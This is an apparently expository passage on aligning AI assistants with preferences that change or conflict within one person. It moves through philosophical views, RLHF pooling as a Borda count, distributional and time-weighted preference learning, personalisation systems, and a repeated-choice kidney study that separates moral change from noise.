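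Better information won't settle such changes either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this the challenge of genuine value change. An assistant that serves whatever the person currently prefers risks shifting those preferences in undesirable ways. Avoiding this requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate change, and they admit that it is not obvious how to do so.

They also object that aggregation treats a person as a collection of "time-slices" and ignores her practical unity. The idea comes partly from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A person has one body and one life to lead, so she has to act as a single agent however mixed her desires are. Marek thinks that he used to be wrong, not that his former self has been outvoted. When Victor throws away a packet, he is taking a side in his own conflict rather than arbitrating between two parties.

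Pettigrew does give unity some role, since he holds that a person ought to give weight to her other selves because they belong to the same person. That explains why Victor should care about himself at seventy, but not what it is to repudiate a desire. The objection does little to support the defenders of stability, however. A person can remain one agent through a complete change of values, and Marek's life may be more coherent because his values changed.

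Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the target and ask instead how a good assistant should behave. Such an assistant would not pretend to know which of two hard choices is better, and it would let a person's values change through acceptable forms of exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift. This is good advice for an assistant, but it doesn't specify which forms are acceptable. They expect society to work that out collectively.

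### Limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran's "Constructive Alignment" tries to turn such a line into mathematics. They divide a person's preferences into layers:

- short-term wants, such as comfort or relief
- instrumental goals, which are means to some further outcome
- identity, meaning long-term plans, standards and commitments
- abstract values, such as security or benevolence

An AI system may pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only in ways that respect certain limits on how her preferences develop. One limit concerns disagreement between the layers. If D(t) is the disagreement at time t, the system must satisfy

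D(0) + γ × D(1) + γ² × D(2) + … ≤ ε

where ε is the total that the designers will tolerate and γ, which is at most 1, can discount disagreement further in the future. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to calculate D. Where the layers give only rankings, they suggest counting the pairs that two layers rank in opposite orders.

Suppose Nora's evening ranking expresses her short-term wants, and her morning ranking expresses a commitment to becoming a scholar. The evening ranking puts the series first, then friends, then studying, and the morning ranking reverses that order. Both put the feed last. The layers disagree about three of the six pairs, so D is 0.5. Ten such evenings add up to 5 if γ is 1.

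Low disagreement can be pleasant to live with, but it doesn't show that anything has gone right. The system could lower D by making study more enjoyable in the evenings or by persuading Nora to stop caring about scholarship, and the formula would count both as the same improvement. Ruth scores well from the start because deprivation has brought all her layers into agreement. Victor would score better if he gave up wanting to quit. Marek's score may get worse, at least until his appetite changes to match his conscience.

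Kanwal and Tran have other limits that might rule out these cases. One restricts how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences, compared with where they would have gone under a baseline such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. But minimal intervention leaves Victor smoking and Ruth at home, and Kanwal and Tran accept that such a baseline is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Another limit requires that a person's factual errors not grow, at least where they influence her preferences. This limit depends least on what any self thinks, because evidence can show that a belief is false. It would help if Ruth believed that girls cannot learn mathematics, but not if she knew all the facts and had stopped hoping.

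Kanwal and Tran also require that the person, looking back with her end-of-period preferences, not want to revise what happened. This gives the final self a veto, even though the system may have helped to create that self. They acknowledge that their framework needs further judgements about which changes are improvements.

### The person someone hopes to become

Perhaps a preference has authority when it belongs to the person someone wants to be. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines an AI adviser that keeps one model of its user as he is and another of his aspirational self, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them. Victor's aspirational self doesn't smoke, so the adviser would support his wish to quit.

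But Lang doubts that an aspirational self can serve as a fixed point. It may be vague, romanticised or contradictory, and even a clear one is rarely stable. A man may aspire to be a great novelist at thirty and an attentive father at forty. His adviser can "drop anchor" by holding him to the values he began with, or "chase the horizon" by adopting each new aspiration. Dropping anchor risks lock-in, where earlier preferences block later change. Chasing the horizon lets him excuse every lapse by announcing new values.

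Lang discusses a lapsed vegetarian who now denies that vegetarianism was ever part of who she wanted to be. The adviser may have misunderstood her, or she may have changed her mind, or she may be excusing a weakness. Lang would by default support the outlook she has endorsed after deliberation. Its history and its place in her identity count in its favour, but she can still overturn it. He cites Huckleberry Finn, who rightly helps the enslaved Jim escape despite his considered belief that doing so is wrong.

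Lang therefore wants the adviser to reason with its user. It would ask what changed and why, and demand a fuller explanation for an abrupt, important and poorly motivated change than for a small one with a clear motive. If the user felt she had betrayed herself, that would suggest a lapse, while feeling distant from her old ideal would suggest a real change. The adviser could decline to update its model until she gave some support for her claim to have changed, but it could not overrule her decisions.

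This uses duration better than a simple cut-off does, because it gives people a way to establish a new value. But it places the burden awkwardly. Marek's conversion was sudden, so he would have to answer more questions than the man whose feed hardened his patriotism over five years in small, well-explained steps. Lang also asks users to show only that their values have changed, not that the new values are justified. That helps an adviser tell a change from a lapse, but a manipulated person could easily pass the test.

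### Approval before and after

A natural way to judge an influence is to ask the person afterwards whether she is glad of it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed such a test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. A cafeteria can nudge customers towards healthy dishes by listing them first. By this test, a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew interprets this as the judgment a person would make afterwards if she had all the evidence, unlimited time and no irrational habits of thought.

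The test is less neutral than it sounds, because someone must decide which habits are irrational. Suppose a nudge leads a man to raise his monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. If he cares much less about his retired self than about his present one, his approval of the nudge will depend on whether his idealised self keeps that attitude. Pettigrew thinks the government should nearly always use the man's own conception of rationality.

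A deeper problem arises when a choice changes the values by which the person will judge it. In *As Judged by Themselves*, L. A. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that Sunstein's own test gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, since people might be happy whichever way they went. If the government nudged a contentedly childless man into adopting, he would probably love the child and be glad of the nudge, but he might also have been glad of a nudge against adopting.

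People can later approve of even a plainly bad choice. In an example that Pettigrew adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child who won't face that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one, so she will be glad she didn't wait. But her future gladness gives her no reason to conceive now.

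Asking before as well as after would block the nudge to Deborah, but this stricter test also fails. Pettigrew describes a man who slightly prefers parenthood beforehand and would still slightly prefer it afterwards, but would see very little value in his life as a parent. He would approve at both times and end up much worse off. Pettigrew would still ask at both times, but use the weighted average of the man's selves instead of his preferences at the moment. The table gives Pettigrew's figures for two prospective parents, with three quarters of the weight on the present self.

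| | Happy parent | Unhappy parent |
|---|---|---|
| Childless life, rated before | 12 | 120 |
| Parent's life, rated before | 8 | 128 |
| Childless life, rated after adopting | 4 | 8 |
| Parent's life, rated after adopting | 128 | 12 |
| Weighted value of adopting | 38 | 99 |
| Weighted value of staying childless | 12 | 120 |

For the unhappy parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Staying childless is worth more, because he would keep rating that life at 120. The test therefore forbids the nudge for him but allows it for the happy parent.

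That second verdict is surprising, because Pettigrew introduces the nudge to the happy parent as one that seems illegitimate. On his figures, the later rating of 128 is so high that the test would forbid the nudge only if the present self had more than about 97 per cent of the weight. Anyone who can make people pleased enough with their new values can pass the same test, which is a serious weakness if the influence comes from an AI system that benefits from the change.

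Pettigrew adds a safeguard for people who haven't decided how much weight to give their future selves. The government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence that they would choose weights that support the nudge. Otherwise it would be shaping its citizens' ends, which he compares to putting party propaganda in schools.

### Whether legitimacy needs a judge

In his comparison with propaganda, Pettigrew objects that a powerful actor shaped the nudged parent's preferences. This objection does not depend on any self's approval. He does not rest it on autonomy either, because on a familiar account of autonomy, a person's ends are her own if she endorses them after reflecting on how she came by them, and the nudged parent meets that condition.

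This is the third view at its most independent, but power alone can't distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Parents and schools have enormous power over children and deliberately shape their values, and most people think they should. Kanwal and Tran point out that this idea of moral education goes back to Aristotle. We need a view about what schools are for before we can separate their lessons in fairness from their lessons in party loyalty.

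Self-determination looks like a more general standard, by which a change would be legitimate to the extent that the person directed it and could have resisted it. But we have to decide which self must be in control. When Fernando signs away part of his pension, he directs his own future, but he loses that control once he retires and wants the money back. He can lock himself in if his earlier consent is enough, but he can't make a binding promise if his later consent is necessary.

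We can also judge a change by what would have stopped it. Nicotine would have made Victor crave cigarettes however good the case against smoking was, and Ruth would probably have wanted an education if her family had let her have one. Marek might have kept eating meat if someone had answered the argument that persuaded him. By this standard, a change is legitimate if it responds to reasons and illegitimate if it would have happened regardless of them. This explains the first three cases without relying on any self's judgment or on how long a preference lasts.

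The third view does, however, need an account of what counts as a reason. A believer may regard a vision as an excellent reason to change her life, while a sceptic regards it as a symptom of illness. If the assistant adopts the believer's standard, it still relies on one of her selves. It can do without her approval only by adopting a standard that other people have chosen, such as the sceptic's, and that she may reject.

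It also can't rank preferences that arose in acceptable ways. Nora may have come to love studying because she had good teachers, and the series because it is good television. Her assistant would then have no grounds for excluding either preference, and would still have to decide how to fill the hour.

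## What AI training does with preferences that vary

Most developers would log Nora's choices, train a model on the log and let the model plan her hour, without having the assistant weigh all this first. But the log would include choices from selves with conflicting preferences, so training would still have to combine those preferences or favour some over others, even if nobody intended it to.

### Learning rewards from pairs of answers

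Chatbot developers mostly collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they fit a reward function to these choices and then adjust the chatbot until it produces answers that score highly. To connect choices with scores, they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model:

chance of choosing A over B = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

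Here r(A) is the reward for A. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and k set to 1, so if A's reward is two points higher than the other option's, A has an 88 per cent chance of being chosen.

Training adjusts r to make the logged choices as likely as possible. Each choice adds a loss of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave that choice. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen option scored two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scored two points lower. Each option has only one score, so if Nora prefers studying to watching the series in the morning but the reverse at night, the model treats the variation as noise.

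Suppose that in each of her three contexts Nora compares every pair of activities equally often and always picks the one she rates higher at the time. Across the whole log, friends beat studying, studying beats the series, and friends beat the series, each two thirds of the time. The feed always loses, so its score would fall without limit without a small penalty for extreme scores in the training loss. The best-fitting scores for the other three are about 0.47 for friends, 0 for studying and −0.47 for the series.

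With those scores, the model predicts that friends will beat studying 61 per cent of the time and beat the series 72 per cent of the time. The true figure is 67 per cent in each case, so both predictions are wrong, but their average is right. Training has matched each activity's average win rate but got individual pairs wrong.

### Pooling as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when developers pool choices over a hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks the options by Borda count, meaning each option's average chance of beating the others. A hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward function's input. It may be who is choosing or the day of the week, so the result applies to one changeable person as well as to a crowd.

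The pattern in Nora's fit explains this. At the minimum of the loss, each option's predicted average success matches its actual average, apart from a small correction for the penalty. Options with higher scores have higher predicted averages, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as their actual averages.

The Borda count is easier to calculate as a vote. With four activities, each self gives three points to its favourite, two to the next, one to the third and none to the last.

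| Activity | Morning | Evening | Weekend | Total with equal logs | Score if 80% of logs are from evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1.3 |
| See friends | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Watch a series | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Scroll a feed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Nora's selves have equal logs, friends get the most points. Multiplying the evening self's ratings by three doesn't change this result, because the points depend only on the order of the activities. Borda counting therefore avoids having to put the selves' ratings on one scale, but only by ignoring how strongly each self feels.

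If each of the other two selves supplies 10 per cent of the logs, as in the last column, the series comes first. The amount of data from each self determines its weight, as it did when the assistant averaged her ratings. If the other two selves share the remaining logs equally, the series comes first whenever more than 60 per cent of the logs come from evenings.

Intensity can still affect the result if Nora sometimes picks the option she rates lower. If she follows Boltzmann rationality with k = 1, her evening self picks studying over the feed 73 per cent of the time with the original ratings and 95 per cent with the tripled ones. Her stronger feelings make her choices more consistent, which changes the average probabilities that the Borda count uses.

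The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a reward function that can give any option any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of learned voting rules, cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, but a chatbot's possible answers form a vast, structured space, and the model changes while developers collect the data. In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores agreed closely with the Borda count, but for a large chatbot it is safer to treat the theorem as an approximation.

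Even when the conditions hold, the result depends on which other activities are on the list. Suppose the assistant adds revising notes and doing practice problems, and each of Nora's selves rates both just below studying. There are now six activities, so each self gives its top choice five points. Studying now scores 12 and friends 11, although two of her three selves still prefer friends to studying. Friends would beat every other activity in a head-to-head vote, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists the failure to pick such a winner among the known faults of Borda counting. A developer who offers many kinds of study session therefore tilts the result towards studying without asking Nora anything.

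Borda counting sometimes gives the same order as averaging utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for when the context shifts each option's utility by independent random amounts from the same well-behaved distribution. Nora's ratings don't meet these conditions, because her rating for studying moves by seven points and her rating for the feed by one, and studying tends to fall when the series rises.

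One example of a bad mismatch is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students with low incomes, but poorer students need the information badly. Averaging utilities would favour including it, since the benefit to a few is large and the nuisance to the rest is small, but pooled comparisons favour leaving it out.

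Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that uses only comparisons will sometimes fail to rank options by their average utility. Pettigrew's two groups of three people show why, since they had identical rankings but different averages. Fitting a model to numerical ratings would recover the average, but it would also bring back the problem of scale. The average is also not always better. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences can be dangerous, and within one person that might be whichever self has a craving.

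### Learning a spread of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option. The loss when someone chooses A over B is

−log Φ( [μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[σ(A)² + σ(B)²] )

where Φ converts its input into the probability that a draw from A's range exceeds a draw from B's. The other version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded is changing people's minds about that option.

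One test of the method used a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpful answers and half reward harmless ones. The training data did not label which standard applied, so the standard was a hidden context. When the mean-and-deviation version was trained only on the helpfulness half, the options themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores. The figure was 77 per cent when it was trained only on the harmlessness half. It fell to 53 per cent on the pooled data, so the method had detected the conflict without labels.

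They also tested the reward functions on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward function trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time, and the evenly spaced version did so 32 per cent of the time. Learning the spread of scores helped only when the researchers used it cautiously, judging each answer by the bottom one per cent of its range. The rate then fell to 13 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was only 2 points below that of the standard method.

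For Nora's hour, that caution would favour friends, whose lowest rating is 5, against 2 for studying and 1 for the series. But it can fail in the same way as shrinking the scores of unsteady activities. If the model learned the means and deviations of Nora's ratings for dancing (6, 6 and 9) and cooking (always 5), the bottom one per cent of the range for dancing would start at 7 − 2.33 × 1.41 = 3.7, below cooking's 5, so the model would again choose cooking. The evenly spaced version could avoid this because it does not fit the ratings to a bell curve.

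Neither version learns when Nora wants the series. Both can detect that her opinion varies, but the assistant needs a record of the context to suggest studying in the morning and television at night.

### Giving recent choices more weight

Developers usually know one piece of context, the date of each choice. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) uses these dates to handle preferences that drift. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the language model, without a separate reward function. The model's implied reward for an answer grows as training makes that answer more likely than it was at the start. Ordinary DPO counts every comparison equally, however old it is.

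Their version, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the loss for a comparison made at time t by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about fourteen steps, and one from a hundred steps ago has less than 1 per cent of the weight of the newest.

The method requires no information about how preferences changed, only that the total change stays within a known budget, B. This budget also sets the discount used in the proof, γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T)), where d is the number of parameters and T is the number of steps. With 8 parameters, 100 steps and a budget of 2, γ is 0.95. For a simple class of models, the expected loss of reward provably falls in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, compared with the usual n^(−1/2) when preferences stay fixed. Halving the error therefore takes sixteen times as much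 data instead of four times as much. It is also hard to see how anyone would know a real person's budget in advance.

Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated drift. In one set of experiments, they shifted survey answers on global issues from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion over a hundred steps. Their method predicted the final preferences with more than 60 per cent accuracy, against about 55 per cent for ordinary DPO. In other experiments, they labelled answers with one automatic reward model up to a switch point and with a different one afterwards. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, their method led by up to 20 points. The two methods did equally well when nothing had changed. This is good evidence that discounting older data helps when they are out of date, but none of the tests involved real people changing their minds.

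Real people's preferences do seem to drift. *MEMOIR* (2026), which describes a recommender system that models how a user's tastes develop, reports substantial change even among the quarter of users whose tastes drifted least.

Recency weighting is aggregation that gives most of the weight to the present self, and Son and colleagues explicitly treat present preferences as the most important. It suits Marek, who gave up meat after eating it for twenty years. With monthly ratings and γ at 0.95, his new conviction would outweigh the old habit after fourteen months instead of another twenty years. But the formula would do the same for a man who had learned contempt for foreigners from his feed, because it weights ratings only by their date.

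Discounting older entries can also make a daily rhythm look like drift. Suppose Nora's log alternates between weekday mornings and evenings, and each entry counts half as much as the one after it. If training stops after an evening, her evening entries get two thirds of the weight, and the Borda scores are 2.3 for the series, 2 for friends and 1.7 for studying. If it stops after a morning, studying and the series swap scores. Reducing the weights over months instead would nearly eliminate these gaps, so developers need to know which changes are cycles before they choose γ.

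### Separating stable from dynamic preferences

Giving each person her own model avoids pooling her choices with other people's, but a model trained on all of Nora's choices would still average her three selves. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for personal models because an averaged reward suits a typical user who may not exist. She also notes that the same person wants different answers when hurried, under stress or making an important decision.

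Variation within a person may be larger than variation between people. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) compiled 5,001 psychological profiles of 1,667 Reddit users in different contexts. They attribute 74 per cent of the variance to differences between one person's contexts and 26 per cent to lasting differences between people. Psychological profiles are not preferences, and the 74 per cent may partly reflect errors in the profiles. Still, the finding suggests a problem for language models, which gave similar responses whatever the user's state. Reward models did react to the user's state, but some favoured users whom others penalised.

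In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate a person's stable preferences from dynamic ones, which depend on the conversation, or "episode". Their system treats personality, values and social identity as stable, and preferred answer style and goals as dynamic.

These definitions sort preferences by subject, and nobody checks how long each one lasts. A language model reads a conversation, along with the answer the person chose and the one she rejected, and infers a stable preference that would explain the choice. By these definitions, a lifelong liking for short answers is dynamic, while a newly formed political opinion is stable. Nora's wish to relax would probably count as dynamic even if she had it every weekday evening for years.

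To extract the stable part, the system turns each past choice into a list of numbers representing the inferred preference. It then replaces that list with the closest entry in a codebook, a limited set of typical patterns it learns from all users. The codebook has 256 entries for one dataset and 64 for the other. A person may match several entries, so the system can represent her with more than one pattern. Limiting everyone to a small set of shared patterns should discard details specific to a single conversation.

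The system then recombines the two parts. Given a person's codebook entries and a new conversation, one version writes a short description of what she is likely to want there. A separate language model then uses the description to predict which of two answers she will choose. The other version scores each answer directly and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on people and conversations that were not in the training data. The first dataset, Prism, covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the second, Arena, contains votes from visitors to a website that compares chatbots. The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly. The results for written descriptions use one of the two judge models, and those for direct scores use the smaller of two language models.

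| Test | No personalisation | Best rival | EpiPersona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description, Prism | 56.3 | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| Written description, Arena | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.1 |
| Direct score, Prism | 56.6 | 58.3 | 60.2 |
| Direct score, Arena | 51.9 | 56.8 | 59.6 |

Guessing would score 50. EpiPersona's gains are consistent but small, and on Arena they are well within the margins of error of 4 to 6 points. With the larger language model, its lead in direct scoring on Prism shrinks to 0.3 points. More impressively, its accuracy was only about 4 points lower in conversations unlike any in the person's history than in familiar ones, while two rival methods lost 14 and 18 points. If the codebook captures something that carries over between situations, it should help in these unfamiliar conversations.

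Whether separating stable from dynamic preferences produced the gains is less clear. A written summary of stable preferences alone gave 57.5 per cent accuracy on Prism. Adding the current conversation to that summary gave 57.1 or 57.0 per cent, depending on the model, although the researchers describe this as a minor improvement. Removing the codebook from the full system lowered its accuracy to 57.6 per cent. How the system encodes a person's history seems to matter at least as much as separating the two kinds of preference.

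All of these tests measure how well the system predicts choices. If Victor, who has long wanted to quit smoking, reaches for a cigarette, a system that predicted it has succeeded by this measure. EpiPersona isolates the stable component to combine it more accurately with the passing one, so despite its vocabulary, it does not keep only the stable component. On a weekday evening, it should predict that Nora will watch the series. A developer who wanted to serve her lasting values could use the codebook entries alone, but higher predictive accuracy would not show that either design made her better off.

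People's choices can easily differ from their later judgements. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), researchers asked people to rate a chatbot's answers immediately and again after acting on them, and the two ratings often differed. A system that perfectly predicted the first ratings could still give answers that disappoint people later.

### Keeping both sides, or guarding the record

Two other methods from 2026 handle the conflict more explicitly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, train one model on conflicting preferences. Each scenario has two answers, such as one for someone who wants to take a risk and one for someone who wants to avoid it, and each answer has a label for the preference it serves. The loss is the sum of the errors on both answers. Because the label is part of the input, the model can learn a separate response for each preference,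 whereas ordinary pooling would blend them.

Training a small model on only one side of each conflict made it worse at the other. When it learned only from the first side, it chose correctly 85 per cent of the time for that side and 35 per cent for the opposite side. Paired training raised these figures to 88 and 82 per cent. Much of the improvement came from having examples of both sides, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs reached 85 and 74 per cent.

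The model adapts to a user by reading some of her history and inferring which side she is on. For Nora, it might learn to plan equally well for her morning self and her evening self, which avoids the false average. But when she asks in the evening for a plan that covers next month, the model must still decide which self to serve.

*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORE, a system that keeps a lasting record of a user's preferences and controls what may change it. For each topic, the record holds a probability for every possible preference, including "unknown". When a message arrives, CORE estimates what it suggests about the user's preferences and how relevant, ambiguous and surprising it is. CORE then adds the evidence to the record, defers it until the user has been clearer, or ignores it. It can also ask the user a question.

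If the system commits to an update, it multiplies the probability of each preference in its record by exp(g × Δ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Δ is the message's support for that preference, and g, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message can change the record. Suppose the record gives a probability of 0.8 that Nora's favourite evening activity is studying and 0.2 that it is watching a series. She then sends a message while tired that supports the series by 2 and studying by 0. If g is 0, nothing changes. If g is 0.5, the probability of the series rises to 0.40, and if g is 1, it rises to 0.65, making the series the more probable favourite.

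Repeated weak evidence can have the same effect. A system that always sets g to 1 would put the series ahead after three messages that each supported it by only 0.5. CORE's designers use this arithmetic to argue that a system should not update on every passing remark, though they accept that one that never updated would miss real changes. They report that CORE aligned with users' preferences better than rival methods on two existing benchmarks, and was more resistant to ambiguity and social pressure on a benchmark of their own.

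Repetition is a poor guide to value, although it is an easy test for what belongs in such a record. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) applies the test to 1,554 histories of what people engaged with online, each covering one person and one category of content. It classes 77 per cent as reinforced, because the person kept coming back, 13 per cent as diminishing and 1 per cent as brief bursts, which leaves 9 per cent unexplained. It advises treating reinforced preferences as usually safe to keep, letting diminishing ones fade and discounting bursts unless later behaviour supports them. By this test, Victor's smoking would count as reinforced, and so would a taste that the platform had cultivated for a year.

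CORE learns when to commit from training examples that include the right answer, rather than relying on repetition. Later training rewards it for matching such answers. If Marek says he no longer eats meat, whether CORE commits to that preference will depend partly on how the people who prepared the examples judged similar statements.

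## Can a learner tell changed values from noise?

Whoever labels Marek's statement for CORE has to judge whether he has changed his mind or is having an off day. Aggregation and the search for stable components both depend on that judgement. A slip made on an off day doesn't express the view of any of his selves, so it should get no weight in the aggregation, and it isn't part of his stable component.

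Two conflicting answers are weak evidence of a change, because people often contradict themselves when nothing has changed. Suppose Nora prefers friends to studying and gives that answer 85 per cent of the time, slipping on the other 15 per cent. If someone asks her twice and her slips are independent, her answers conflict whenever she slips on exactly one of the two occasions. The chance of that is

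2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255

She therefore contradicts herself on 25.5 per cent of repeated pairs even though her values stay the same. A developer who read every contradiction as a change in her values would be wrong about all of those pairs.

### Disagreement that grows with time

Noise and lasting change affect disagreement differently as the time between two answers grows. If random slips are the only cause, a person's answers to the same question disagree as often a minute apart as a year apart. A lasting change causes disagreement only between answers given before it and answers given after it, and a longer gap is more likely to contain such a change. Repeating questions within a single session measures the noise floor, the rate of disagreement when values have had almost no time to change.

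Moods make choices on different days conflict more often, but a longer gap between those days doesn't increase the conflict. Trait-state models would count this as the effect of the occasion. The table compares three versions of Nora, all of whom slip 15 per cent of the time. One has no other source of variation. Another has a mood one day in ten that reverses her preference for the whole day. The last has a 2 per cent chance each week of permanently switching her preference. The figures are the percentages of repeated pairs that conflict.

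| Gap between the two answers | Slips only | Slips and moods | Slips and lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| One week | 25.5 | 34.3 | 26.5 |
| Ten weeks | 25.5 | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| Twenty-six weeks | 25.5 | 34.3 | 45.5 |

At ten weeks, moods and lasting change produce almost the same amount of disagreement between answers. A learner that had only same-session repeats and answers ten weeks apart could not tell them apart, so it needs to repeat questions after gaps of several lengths and at different times of day. Nora's morning and evening answers would disagree a lot at twelve hours apart and much less at twenty-four, and an assistant that always asked at eight in the evening would miss the difference.

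Disagreement between answers can also grow without any change in values. If Nora gets bored and her slip rate rises from 15 to 25 per cent during a study, her first and last answers will conflict 32.5 per cent of the time even if her values have not changed. Repeating questions within every session, not just the first, would reveal this, because 37.5 per cent of the repeats in her last session would conflict. The estimated noise floor can also be too low if she remembers what she said ten minutes ago and repeats it to be consistent.

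The test needs about 400 independent pairs of answers at each gap to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 25.5 to 34.5 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A survey of several hundred people can supply them, but Nora's assistant would have to keep questioning her for months, or pool her answers to many different questions and assume that her views on all of them change at a similar rate.

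Even a clear result would show only that a change lasted, not that it was legitimate.

### Who should get the kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, collected the kind of repeated choices this test requires. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, life years to be gained, drinking before diagnosis and past violent crimes. Each of the five sessions had 60 comparisons, and consecutive sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five.

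Six comparisons came up twice in every session. Two were fairly easy, with seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other. Another two had two features favouring each patient and four ties, and the last two had four features favouring each patient. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions each time so that participants would not recognise the comparisons.

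On average, participants departed from their own most frequent answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. These slip rates are shares of single answers, and they would put about 11 to 32 per cent of repeated pairs in conflict. Nora's 25.5 per cent, which corresponds to a slip rate of 15 per cent, is well within that range, so the size of her conflict rate doesn't require a change of values.

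The measure also makes people look steadier than they are, because it compares their choices with a usual answer calculated from those same few choices. Someone who tossed a coin each of the six times she saw a comparison over three sessions would seem, on average, to depart from her usual answer only 34 per cent of the time.

Participants were less consistent on comparisons that were difficult by their own standards and when they weighed more features, and somewhat less consistent when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. But the link with difficulty doesn't support this conclusion, because under Boltzmann rationality people also make more random errors when two options are close in value.

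Their evidence about time is more useful. For each person and session, they fitted a simple statistical model to the 60 answers. They then applied each pair of a person's models to 10,000 random comparisons and scored the agreement between them as

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means the two models make identical predictions, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. Two models that agree on 80 per cent of comparisons, when chance would give 50 per cent, score 0.6. A low score alone is weak evidence of changed values, because sixty noisy answers are not enough to estimate eight priorities exactly, so two sessions would give somewhat different models even if the person's values stayed the same. But if the amount of noise is constant, it should not make the score fall as the gap between sessions grows.

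The score fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. The rank correlation was −0.12, where −1 would mean that a longer gap always went with less agreement. This result is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but time accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in ranks. The calculation pools everyone's pairs of sessions, so some of the fall could arise because people who left longer gaps were less consistent to begin with. Comparing each person's short gaps with their own long ones would rule this out. Keswani and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can try it.

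### Four kinds of participant

The researchers then split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their fitted models. About half the participants count as unstable on each measure by definition.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, then on fewer |
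| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then also relied on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Relied on the most features and kept changing their importance |

People in the last row were also the hardest to predict. In one test, a separate small neural network was trained on each participant's choices, using the Bradley-Terry model, and then predicted choices left out of its training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for a language model (GPT-2) trained on everyone's pooled choices, but it made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups.

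Noise would make people hard to predict even if their values were fixed, so the gap in error rates is not evidence of change. In a stronger test, the researchers trained a network on one session and tracked its errors through the later ones. For people unstable on both measures, errors increased with the number of questions since training when the network had learned from session one, three or four, and the increase narrowly missed significance for session two. Fixed values with a constant slip rate would not produce this increase, but growing carelessness would, so it is necessary to check whether these participants also contradicted themselves more within later sessions.

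For the 147 people who were stable on both measures, the choice between aggregating the sessions and keeping only the stable components hardly matters, because almost any weighting of the sessions gives the same ranking and almost all of that ranking is stable.

The 49 people with stable answers but unstable models are harder to handle. One of them might start by weighing drinking, obesity and waiting time, and end up deciding almost entirely by waiting time. If a learner aggregates her sessions, someone has to decide how much weight her earlier selves get. If it applies a strict test of stability, it keeps waiting time and drops the rest, which gives nearly the same policy as using only her last session. The test therefore favours the self who cares about fewer things, although it appears neutral between them.

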